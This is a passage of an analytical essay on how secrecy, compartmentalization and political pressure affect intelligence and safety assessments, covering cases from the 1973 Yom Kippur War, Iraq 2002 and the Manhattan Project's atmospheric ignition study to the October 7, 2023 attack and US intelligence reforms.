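Discrimination measures how well forecasters separate events that happen from events that don't. The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Given a random pair of events, one that happened and one that didn't, there was also a 94 percent chance that the analysts had assigned a higher probability to the one that happened.

Calibration measures whether events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about three quarters of the events given a 75 percent chance should occur. The analysts were off by about 13 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too cautious. The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The analysts scored 0.074, while someone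 who always forecast the overall rate at which events occurred would have scored 0.240.

The Canadian analysts were more underconfident on hard questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. The Iraq estimate, by contrast, was overconfident on a question of the highest importance. If analysts are normally cautious when the stakes are high, the overconfidence about Iraq needs a special explanation, and pressure is a reasonable candidate. This is only suggestive, since the Canadians worked for a different government and were mostly forecasting events, not judging what a dictator had hidden.

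Tetlock and Mellers doubted that the questions were hard. Fifty-nine percent of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead, and the analysts got more than half of them almost perfectly right. In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes examined 3,622 forecasts and were able to score 2,013. They again found that the analysts were accurate but too cautious. The analysts also did as well on the key judgments that led their reports as on the rest. This result weakens the objection, though key judgments can also be easy.

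A good average can also hide the one error that matters, so Zeira might have scored well over his career. An analyst who gives war a 10 percent chance on 100 occasions, when war breaks out on only one of them, earns a Brier score of 0.018, far better than the Canadians' average.

### Forecasters without clearances

If secret information helps analysts forecast, they should forecast better than people who have only newspapers. A widely repeated claim is that amateur "superforecasters" did 30 percent better than intelligence officers who could read classified reports. The claim comes from tournaments sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Mellers, won. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes two years in which the project's 743 volunteers made more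 than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events.

The usual evidence for the claim is Goldstein and colleagues' comparison of the project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, a classified site where intelligence employees traded on the outcomes of events. The price of a bet reflected the crowd's estimate. On a version of the Brier score, where lower is better, the project's best method scored 0.15, about 35 percent lower than the classified market's 0.23. But that method used a weighting formula to combine individual forecasts, while the market used prices. According to a review titled *Good Judgment Project*, this difference explains part of the gap, because the classified market had few trades. When the project's volunteers used a market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts in theirs.

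The comparison was also mislabeled. Oliver, commenting on that review, points out that the comparison covered 139 questions and drew on thousands of forecasters, only some of whom were superforecasters. The analysts in the market were not necessarily specialists in the subjects they bet on.

The tournament shows that access to secrets gave no obvious advantage on these questions, which is surprising, but not that amateurs beat expert analysts by 30 percent. The finding about secrets may not extend to hidden weapons programs, because a tournament needs questions whose answers soon become public.

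*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the classified market with 99 forecasts from 41 ordinary intelligence reports. Experienced analysts estimated the probability that each forecast's wording implied, and the market was more accurate than those estimates. Mandel replied in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* that the analysts' own forecasts, made after seeing the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market. Their readings of the reports also closely tracked their personal opinions, so the study may not have measured what the reports meant. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found that the agencies struggled to use such crowd forecasts regularly even after paying for two platforms.

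None of these studies compares forecasts made with and without political pressure, or with and without restrictions on who could see the files. They are good evidence that secret assessment can work well on ordinary questions, so it is hard to argue that secrecy ruins judgment in general. They provide little evidence about rare and politically charged questions, so the case that secrecy or pressure caused failures has to rest mostly on the details of each failure.

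### How well each mechanism is supported

| Case | Divided information | Secrecy hid weak evidence | Pressure | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 | Strong | Weak | Very weak | Nobody had the job of acting on the facts |
| Israel, 1973 | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Most analysts shared the Concept |
| Iraq, 2002 | Moderate | Strong for biological weapons, moderate for nuclear | Moderate for the confidence, weak for the conclusion | Saddam's record made weapons plausible |

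Divided information explains the most about the failure before September 11, but poor organization explains almost as much, since the people who did see the cables failed to act on them. The two explanations are linked, because sharing a fact helps only if someone is responsible for using it.

Secrecy about the devices explains the most about the 1973 failure, with the Concept close behind. The Concept explains why Zeira expected no war, and secrecy about whether the devices were on explains why his superiors trusted him so completely. This ranking depends on the superiors' testimony that they thought the devices were on. If Raz is right that Dayan knew they were off, pressure ranks higher, and secrecy mainly explains why Meir and Elazar were fooled.

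The causes are hardest to rank for Iraq because the estimate contained two errors. The first was the belief that Saddam had weapons. His past behavior best explains it, and opening the files or removing the pressure probably would not have changed that belief in October 2002. The second was analysts' certainty about the biological weapons, which source secrecy best explains. Pressure ranks behind these two causes. The best evidence for it is the public white paper and the agencies' failure to change their conclusions when they had new evidence in the months after the inspectors returned.

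## The Manhattan Project's assessment of atmospheric ignition

Famous failures cannot show whether secrecy makes assessments worse in general, so it helps to examine a secret assessment that proved right. During the Second World War, physicists in the Manhattan Project, the secret U.S. program racing to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, asked whether the bomb might start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the air and kill everyone on Earth. They were judging the danger of their own work. They concluded that the air would not ignite, and it did not when they set off the first bomb in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, in a test called Trinity.

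### Teller's question

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the work on bomb design, met eight other physicists in Berkeley, California, in the summer of 1942. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official record of the project's Los Alamos laboratory, lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. The group spent much of its time on a new kind of weapon Teller had been considering. An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Teller wanted to use its heat to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

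Nitrogen nuclei can fuse too, so Teller then asked what the same heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer "got quite excited" and went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He thought that Teller was convinced very quickly, and Oppenheimer as soon as he returned.

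Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) dates Oppenheimer's trip to July 1943. Bethe's date of 1942 is more likely because it fits the official record of the Berkeley meeting. In an earlier interview quoted by Nautilus, Bethe said that he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute" and that Teller's calculations contained unjustified assumptions.

Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos, the isolated New Mexico laboratory that opened in the spring of 1943. Bethe considered Konopinski's calculations much better than his own and thought they had settled the question before the Trinity test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but historians know of it mainly through references in other documents. The publicly available report, LA-602, which they wrote with Cloyd Marvin, is dated August 14, 1946, 13 months after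 the test.

LA-602 probably follows the wartime reasoning, but it does not show exactly which numbers the project's leaders had in July 1945. In October 1945, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions had then depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". But Teller was arguing that a fusion bomb would be safe, which gave him a reason to exaggerate the earlier uncertainty.

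A letter from the physicist Percy Bridgman may have prompted the 1946 report, LA-602. In March of that year, as the military prepared to explode a bomb underwater, Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the explosion might start a fusion reaction in the sea. Bridgman was an expert on high pressures and admitted that he was not an expert on nuclear physics. He thought that any argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe would look "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. The timing fits, but no known document connects the letter to LA-602.

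### The calculation in LA-602

A fire spreads if the burning part heats its surroundings faster than it loses heat. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller applied the same test to a region of very hot air. At the temperatures they considered, atoms break apart into separate nuclei and electrons. Nuclei repel one another because they all carry positive charge, but two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse. The most dangerous of the likely reactions produces a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, and releases 17.7 million electron volts (MeV, a unit physicists use for the energy of single particles).

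The hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off radiation when nuclei deflect them. Because air is transparent, most of this radiation escapes and cannot keep the air hot. The physicists called the ratio of energy losses to energy gains the safety factor. The reaction dies out if this ratio is above 1, because the air cools faster than fusion heats it, but could grow if the ratio is below 1.

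The safety factor falls as the air gets hotter, because hotter nuclei fuse much more often. Yiu's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (2020) puts the energy gained at 11 billion degrees at about a thousandth of the energy lost, a safety factor of about 1,000. But just above 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees, the factor falls to about 1.6. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called this fall the "only disquieting feature" of their result, in an abstract reproduced in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*. At 1.6, the air loses 160 units of energy for every 100 it gains, so the reaction could sustain itself if the true gains were more than 60 percent higher than they had calculated.

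Where the data were uncertain, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately overstated the energy gains from fusion in order to exaggerate the danger. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the paper assumed that they fused whenever they touched with enough energy, and in one version of the calculation at lower energies too. This gave each nucleus an effective target area of 2 barns (a barn is a unit of area used in nuclear physics). Later measurements suggest that the true area probably never exceeds 1 barn. Halving the energy gains would double the lowest safety factor to 3.2. The paper also counted every reaction as releasing the full 17.7 MeV, although many release less.

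The Manhattan Project's physicists also considered other fuels, including hydrogen. Air contains little hydrogen, but a bomb exploded over the ocean could raise clouds of steam, which contain plenty. The physicists checked the reactions between hydrogen and nitrogen nuclei and found that these could not add enough energy to change the result.

The second part of the argument is that no bomb could make enough air hot enough. Heating a small region would not be enough, because the helium nuclei that fusion produces would escape with their energy. They travel about 57 meters through air, so a bomb would have to heat a sphere of at least that radius. Even if all the bomb's energy went into the air, it would need to burn more than a million kilograms of fission fuel to heat the sphere to 10 MeV. The physicists estimated that at most 1 percent of the energy would be available, which raises the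 requirement to more than 100 million kilograms, compared with the roughly six kilograms of plutonium in the Trinity bomb.

A different reaction, in which nitrogen turns into carbon and oxygen, could work in a smaller sphere because its products stop sooner. A radius of 7 meters would make the volume about 540 times smaller, but a bomb would still need well over 100,000 kilograms of fuel. This reaction also releases less energy, so the safety factor is higher.

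The last part of the argument uses Compton scattering, in which radiation and electrons can exchange energy when they collide. Most radiation escapes a small fireball without hitting anything, but in a large one it is likely to strike very hot electrons on its way out and carry off some of their energy as well. The air therefore loses energy faster as the reaction spreads. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated that this would stop a reaction within a distance that was small compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

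"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but did not claim to prove that ignition was impossible. It left open "the distant possibility that some other less simple mode of burning" might keep going. It also noted that a reaction confined to a few hundred meters could still spread dangerous radioactivity around the world. It recommended further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

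### Why the physicists got it right

The physicists could reduce their question to a comparison of two energy rates, which anyone with the right training could redo. Questions about a foreign ruler's intentions rarely take this form, and questions about an AI model's safety may not either. The physics was also fairly well known. The official history described the electrical forces that keep nuclei apart as among the best understood phenomena in modern physics.

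Where the physicists lacked data, they used pessimistic assumptions, so a mistaken assumption in LA-602 was more likely to mean that the real safety factor was higher than calculated. Analysts of Iraq's chemical weapons built one plausible guess on another, so a mistake at any step could make their conclusion wrong. Using pessimistic assumptions works only when the result is still reassuring. If the safety factor had come out at 0.8, the physicists would have needed the missing measurements to tell whether the danger was real or came from their own exaggerations.

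The scientists at Los Alamos were also free to argue with one another. According to Hawkins and colleagues, many of them had seen compartmentalization obstruct other war research and were "vigorously opposed" to it. The military agreed to let information move freely within Los Alamos in return for stricter barriers around it, which was one reason for choosing such a remote site. Groves and his scientific adviser, James Conant, made Oppenheimer responsible for security policy so that officers would not control what scientists told each other.

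This arrangement let Teller raise the possibility that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and let Bethe challenge his calculation directly. Teller changed his mind and helped write the detailed case against the possibility he had raised. In Israel in 1973, by contrast, Zeira's forecast determined whether anyone switched on the devices that could have corrected it.

However, the calculations did not reach everyone who had reason to worry. Oppenheimer had warned Compton of the danger in person, but Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations and so was never sure the danger had been ruled out. Before the test, Fermi joked about taking bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. When the flash lasted longer than Conant expected, he immediately thought the atmosphere might really have ignited. Bethe, who had done the calculation himself, worried only that the bomb might not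 work.

Ignition would have killed the project's leaders and everyone they knew, so they had no career reason to ignore the danger. But they had other reasons to hope the risk was small, because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and a serious risk of ignition could have ended the project. People whose own lives are at stake have a strong incentive to look for danger, but they can still become too confident that there is none.

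The safe outcome of the test is weak evidence that the assessment was good. If ignition is physically impossible, a careless physicist who said the test was safe would have been right too, just as Zeira was right in the spring of 1973. Survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to look back on a test that had ignited the atmosphere.

Later research is better evidence. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that a spreading nuclear detonation was impossible in the Earth's air or oceans. They calculated that a 20-million-megaton bomb could ignite the sea, but only if the sea contained 20 times as much deuterium as it does. *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (Advanced Science News, 2024) describes a reassessment by the nuclear astrophysicists Michael Wiescher and Karlheinz Langanke. Wiescher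 said that people in the early test program did not know how reliable their assumptions were, but that these turned out to be "pretty good". He also said they had missed that neutrons from the explosions would turn nitrogen in the air, the element they had studied, into radioactive carbon-14, which is now in living things everywhere. The amount was too small to be a catastrophe.

### Compton's three in a million

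According to a popular story, the project's leaders accepted a small chance of destroying the world. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in a 1959 magazine article that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million. She added, as quoted by Yiu, "Calculation proved the figures slightly less". Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, nine times smaller. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

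In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had never been such a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. Nautilus also questions how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of her quotations from Compton nearly match passages in his 1956 memoir.

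Compton may well have told Buck about a limit he had in mind, since he took the danger seriously and her account is too specific to dismiss entirely. But her claim that a calculation produced a figure just below that limit is probably wrong. LA-602 contains only a ratio of energies, not a probability of ignition, and there is no obvious way to convert a safety factor of 1.6 into three chances in a million. Bethe testified that Compton did not see the calculations, which makes her claim even less likely, though Bethe was recalling events from decades earlier.

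### The chance that the argument is wrong

Bethe's "simply impossible" describes what follows if the physics and the arithmetic are correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this leaves out part of the risk. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for safety is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure given in a safety report, and P(X|not A) is the chance if the argument contains a serious flaw. Suppose the reported risk is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The second half of the formula is then one in a million. The total risk is about 1,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument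 is flawed.

The same formula shows that slightly less trust in the physicists could have put the risk over Compton's limit, even with the same physics. Suppose, for illustration, that ignition is impossible if the argument is sound and has a one in 10,000 chance if it is flawed. If the chance of a flaw is 1 percent, the total risk is one in a million, which is within the limit. If the chance of a flaw is 5 percent, the total is five in a million, and Compton should have stopped the project.

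Ord and colleagues think that flaws are common enough to matter. They cite a model which suggests that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also examined the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American machine that smashes atomic nuclei together. Part of the case took about 30 steps to show that the collider was very unlikely to destroy the Earth. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 percent. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that the argument ignored how survival biases the evidence. They corrected the mistake and still found the risk to be tiny.

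*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had co-written a safety analysis of a larger collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even a one in a trillion chance of a flaw in the reasoning would be vastly larger than that figure.

The formula has a weakness, because nobody knows the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. An argument can contain a mistake and still reach the right conclusion, so the true value could be far below one in 10,000. One could also use the formula to object to almost any action, since no proof of safety is perfect. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil is no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. That reply does not apply to the Manhattan Project, because Teller had proposed a specific way an atomic bomb could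 cause a disaster.

An independent check reduces the risk most. In the example with a 5 percent chance of a flaw, a second, equally reliable and fully independent argument would leave a 0.25 percent chance that both are flawed. The total risk would fall from five in a million to one in four million. If both arguments contain the same hidden mistake, the second adds nothing, much as a second report from Curveball added little to the first.

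LA-602 contains several arguments against ignition. For the air to ignite, the physicists would have had to be wrong about the energy balance, how much air a bomb could heat, and the effect of Compton scattering. Ord and colleagues praise a similar structure in a later analysis of black holes at a particle collider. But the arguments in LA-602 were not fully independent, because the same small group chose the model and data for all of them.

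Very few people could look for such a mistake. The known contributors all worked for the project, and the government kept LA-602 classified until 1973, according to Nautilus. By then the nuclear powers had exploded hundreds of bombs in the atmosphere. Bethe and Teller were among the best-qualified people in the world to judge the question, and Teller had initially held the opposite view. Still, a physicist outside the project might have identified a "less simple mode of burning", a possibility the report left open.

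### Castle Bravo

Excellent physicists at the same laboratory later made a serious mistake about a bomb. In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a fusion bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons (million tons of TNT), but the actual yield was 15 megatons, two and a half times the middle of that range. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

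The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as almost inert. But the explosion's fast neutrons also broke up lithium-7, which produced more tritium. Ord and colleagues classify this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the relevant theory but left out an important reaction, an omission that checking their arithmetic would not have revealed.

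If the physicists had underestimated the energy from fusion by a factor of 2.5, the smallest safety factor in LA-602 would have fallen from 1.6 to 0.64, and the air would have gained energy faster than it lost it. At 11 billion degrees, the same error would have reduced the safety factor only from 1,000 to 400. It would also have made little difference to the argument about heating the air, since the Trinity bomb fell short of the heating required by a factor of millions.

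The two calculations also had different purposes. Castle Bravo's designers wanted to know how large the explosion would probably be, so they left out a reaction they thought unimportant. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were calculating the worst case, so they included reactions they considered unlikely and exaggerated those they could not measure. This made them less vulnerable to misjudging a reaction, but it could not protect them from overlooking one.

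## What intelligence services have tried as remedies

Bethe could correct Teller because both men had the same facts and neither depended on the other for his job. Intelligence services have tried to produce that kind of disagreement by setting up rival groups of analysts, appointing official critics and writing rules for how analysts should argue. Israel began doing this after the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Its reforms faced a severe test on October 7, 2023, when Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

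### Rival assessments in Israel

The Agranat Commission wanted to end Military Intelligence's near-monopoly on assessment, so that a prime minister would at least learn when the experts disagreed. It proposed that the Mossad get its own analysts, that the foreign ministry's researchers take over political analysis, and that Military Intelligence concentrate on enemy armies. A civilian adviser would help the prime minister compare their views. Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, traces similar proposals to a 1963 committee, whose advice the government largely ignored.

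Most of the commission's changes did not last either. Zamir, who had run the Mossad during the war, blamed Military Intelligence for refusing to give up its dominance. He also blamed politicians, because two senior ministers did not want Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin to gain so much control over intelligence, and Rabin did not think this worth a quarrel. Three later panels returned to the question, but Military Intelligence still had the largest analysis staff in 2023. Oren thinks the reform's best result was the talented new analysts it brought into the Mossad and the foreign ministry.

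In 2023, Israel's Military Intelligence shared the work of assessing Gaza with the Shin Bet, the domestic security service. According to an analysis published by Lawfare, the Shin Bet had the main responsibility for warning, although its core mission was counterterrorism. The Shin Bet's own inquiry later recommended that the army handle warnings of war.

Both agencies believed that Hamas was deterred, and according to Roll much of that belief came from the political leadership. Agencies that share a belief tend to miss the same attacks. A second agency helps most when it has different sources or starts from different assumptions, and the reforms did not guarantee either.

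### Team B

The American Team B exercise began with a reasonable complaint. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a professor at the University of Chicago, compared 51 Pentagon forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers with what the Soviet Union had deployed. Each forecast gave a range. Rovner notes that the low end never exceeded the true number, and even the high end exceeded it in only nine cases. The forecasts were based on National Intelligence Estimates, so Wohlstetter concluded that the agencies kept underestimating the Soviet Union and had not learned from their mistakes.

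In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed that an independent group assess Soviet forces in competition with the intelligence agencies. Supporters argued that analysts had little reason to reopen their own past conclusions. William Colby, the CIA's director, objected that a temporary group could hardly do the job more thoroughly than the agencies. A review of ten years of estimates then found that they had usually identified new Soviet weapons well but had missed the scale of the 1960s missile buildup. It also found that recent estimates explained their evidence better. Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, approved the competition in May 1976.

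The outsiders were supposed to draw their own conclusions from the same secret evidence. Bush let the board largely choose them, and the experts on the panel studying Soviet objectives all held hawkish views. They spent much of their effort criticizing old estimates and rarely cited classified intelligence. The historian Lawrence Freedman wrote that the two assessments "did not engage."

Team B predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it built 235. The panel also thought the Soviets were developing beam weapons at a site where they were testing rocket engines. It suspected that Moscow could detect submarines without listening for them, though it had no evidence of such a system. It called the absence of one "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed it. Analysts of Iraq made the same mistake in 2002,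 when they treated searches that found nothing as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well.

The panel also interpreted an arms buildup as aggression and arms control as a trick, so nothing the Soviets did could have changed its mind. Suppose a panel would call a threat grave 95 percent of the time when it is grave and 90 percent of the time when it isn't. A reader who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the threat was grave should raise that to only about 51 percent after hearing the panel call it grave. Such a panel's arguments might still be worth reading. Richard Lehman, a senior intelligence officer who considered the exercise a farce, thought some of the technical debate was useful, especially on Soviet air defenses.

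Team B's failure is therefore better evidence against choosing critics for their conclusions than against outside review. Bush could have added experts who thought the estimates were too alarming, or asked the outsiders to make forecasts that someone would score later.

### Official dissent and real dissent

Israel's Military Intelligence created a review unit in 1974 to contradict the assessments of its other branches. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase that Al Majalla translates as "the opposite turned out to be true". When everyone shares an assumption and nobody wants to risk a career by questioning it, services use devil's advocates like these, who can disagree safely because it is their job.

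That safety has a drawback, because colleagues learn little from a devil's advocate's disagreement alone. Suppose they put the chance of an attack in the coming weeks at 2 percent. If the review unit always argues against the prevailing view, its objection should leave their estimate at 2 percent unless it offers new evidence or a better argument. But a warning from an ordinary analyst who warns before half of all attacks and in only 2 percent of quiet periods should raise their estimate to about 34 percent.

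Sincere dissenters have also done better than devil's advocates in experiments. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate, varying what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter stimulated the group's thinking more than any of the three. In related work that year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

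*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tended to look for information that supported their favorite option. Including a member who preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

Assigned dissent can still be better than none. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups seeking consensus, although their members were less satisfied. None of these groups faced a decision as serious as whether to mobilize an army, but the results suggest that an agency should first look for someone who already disagrees, and appoint a devil's advocate only if it can't find one.

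### What happened before October 7, 2023

Israeli intelligence learned the outline of Hamas's invasion plan in 2018 and obtained a detailed version, code-named Jericho Wall, in May 2022. ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* describes testimony about the plan to a review panel led by Roni Numa, a retired general. Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described forces that Hamas hoped to build, and did not expect an attack soon. Southern Command, which was responsible for Gaza, had prepared for a much smaller assault than Hamas planned, with at worst six to eight breaches of the border by several dozen fighters.

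Two or three junior officers in Military Intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, a sergeant known as V, worked in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. In late September or early October 2023, V warned the Gaza Division's intelligence director and other senior intelligence officers by email that Hamas no longer had "a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel responded to V's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." The Institute for Defense Analyses quotes both the email and the response.

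V was relying on more than the document. According to a Lawfare article, Unit 8200 had collected details of Hamas training to invade Israel and take up to 250 hostages. The warning reached people who could have passed it on, but they discounted it because they believed that Hamas did not want a war and could not manage an attack on that scale.

The head of the review unit warned of a different danger, that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He sent notes to decision-makers in the army and the government on September 21 and 26, and made the same argument at two intelligence meetings that week, the second attended by the head of Military Intelligence. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* bases this account on a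 television report about a letter he wrote in December, after the attack. If the letter is accurate, he was right that a confrontation was coming, but decision-makers who believed him might have prepared for rockets instead of an invasion.

His unit had shrunk to a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One year later lessons from Israel's October 7 intelligence failures*. The army had also set up separate "red teams" that autumn to question its assumptions about Hamas, but at the end of September they largely supported the prevailing view that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, did not want to escalate. So within about a week, one official critic told leaders that Hamas would soon act, and others told them it probably wouldn't.

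Some commanders also lacked facts about Jericho Wall, Hamas's attack plan. Several senior officers who reviewed it in the year before the attack did not know that its core dated from 2018, according to testimony to the Numa panel. Southern Command might have asked for more troops if it had known that Hamas had been developing the plan for five or six years, according to people familiar with the panel's discussions. Herzi Halevi, who became the army's chief of staff in January 2023, says he did not learn of the plan until late October 2023.

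### The same problem with secret sources

The night before the attack, Hamas's elite fighters began activating SIM cards that the Shin Bet had secretly planted in Gaza. Michigan Public (2025) reports that agents dismissed the activations because fighters had activated a similar number at the same time a year earlier. Zeira had reasoned similarly about Egypt's repeated exercises.

Halevi heard about the cards at 3:20 a.m. and held a call with senior commanders ten minutes later. As Ilnai (2026) recounts in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7*, they agreed to prepare quietly so that Hamas would not notice and discover the source. The head of the Operations Directorate ordered caution "in order to preserve the sensitive sources". A senior air force officer, who had received a similar instruction, went back to sleep. Halevi asked for ground forces at a beach and a tunnel,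 but the army sent no extra troops to either.

Ilnai relies mostly on unnamed officers, and he does not think source protection was the only reason for the weak response. The government wanted calm in Gaza, Hamas had worked hard to deceive Israel, and almost everyone on duty thought an attack unlikely. Still, the Agranat Commission had warned against this kind of source protection after Zeira left his listening devices off, writing that "the existence of the sources is not an end in itself". As far as Ilnai could tell, the army never turned that warning into written rules for deciding when to risk a source.

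The army sometimes changed its practice after a death. Ram Dor, a former division intelligence officer, recalls that the army once reopened a road in southern Lebanon because it thought the batteries in a planted bomb had run down. A report from the previous day had not reached him because it came from a source he was not cleared to know about. A soldier stepped on the bomb and died, and the army changed its policy on using such sources.

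### How Israel investigated itself

The army published its first findings in February 2025. JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct 7* quotes an army official as saying that there had been no "systematic or significant effort" to challenge Israel's strategy over the years. This is striking because the army had kept a unit for that purpose since 1974. But the statement is compatible with the unit's four objections in September, which did little to reopen a policy that had lasted for years.

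A committee led by the retired general Sami Turgeman then reviewed the army's investigations. According to Israel National News, it concluded in November 2025 that units had gathered high-quality information before the attack, so a lack of intelligence did not cause the surprise. ynet reports that the committee considered only nine of the 25 investigations thorough and judged 11 partial and five too poor to learn from.

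Units had investigated themselves, and ynet's *Between accountability and absurdity* notes that several senior officers helped review their own actions. The Turgeman committee, which was outside the units, corrected some of this but left out the politicians and the other security agencies. Similarly, the members of Numa's panel can ask why officers disbelieved the plan, but their mandate does not cover the government's policy toward Hamas.

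In 1973, Zamir could take Marwan's message straight to the prime minister because he ran the Mossad. In 2023, by contrast, no senior figure spent months arguing for a different view, as Roll points out. V, who had evidence, held a low rank, and the review unit's head could reach the leaders but had mainly an argument to offer them.

### Sharing and standards in the United States

American reformers paid more attention to access. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the agencies, a job the CIA's director had previously done while also running the CIA. The new director sets priorities and puts together the national intelligence budget, but cannot simply give orders to the many agencies that still belong to the Defense Department.

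Intelligence Community Directive 501, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in January 2009, required agencies to let cleared staff at other agencies find out that a report existed and request it. Anyone who refused a request had to justify the refusal, and the director could settle the dispute. The directive allowed exemptions for especially sensitive material.

On December 25 of that year, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit, but his bomb did not detonate properly. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria in November, and the agencies also had reports about a plot by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. A White House review found that analysts had access to this information but did not put it together, and that no office had taken responsibility for following the threat through. Wider sharing had removed much of the obstacle that kept the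 FBI from learning about Mihdhar, but it had not made anyone responsible for acting on the information.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the set of analytic standards that the agencies adopted in 2007, addresses the way the Iraq estimate hid weak evidence. It requires writers to describe the quality of their sources, consider alternatives and explain changes from earlier judgments. The agencies also began requiring the heads of collection services to assess the strengths and weaknesses of the sources behind an estimate's most important judgments. Such a rule might have forced the CIA to write down its doubts about Curveball before the Iraq war.

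The November 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran is an encouraging example. It reversed an earlier assessment and judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons work in the autumn of 2003. This conclusion was inconvenient for the White House, which had been warning about Iran's nuclear ambitions. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and only some activities afterwards, which broadly supports the estimate. Critics objected that the estimate underplayed Iran's continuing uranium enrichment. One good result cannot show that the new rules caused it, and analysts may also have become wary of overstating threats after Iraq.

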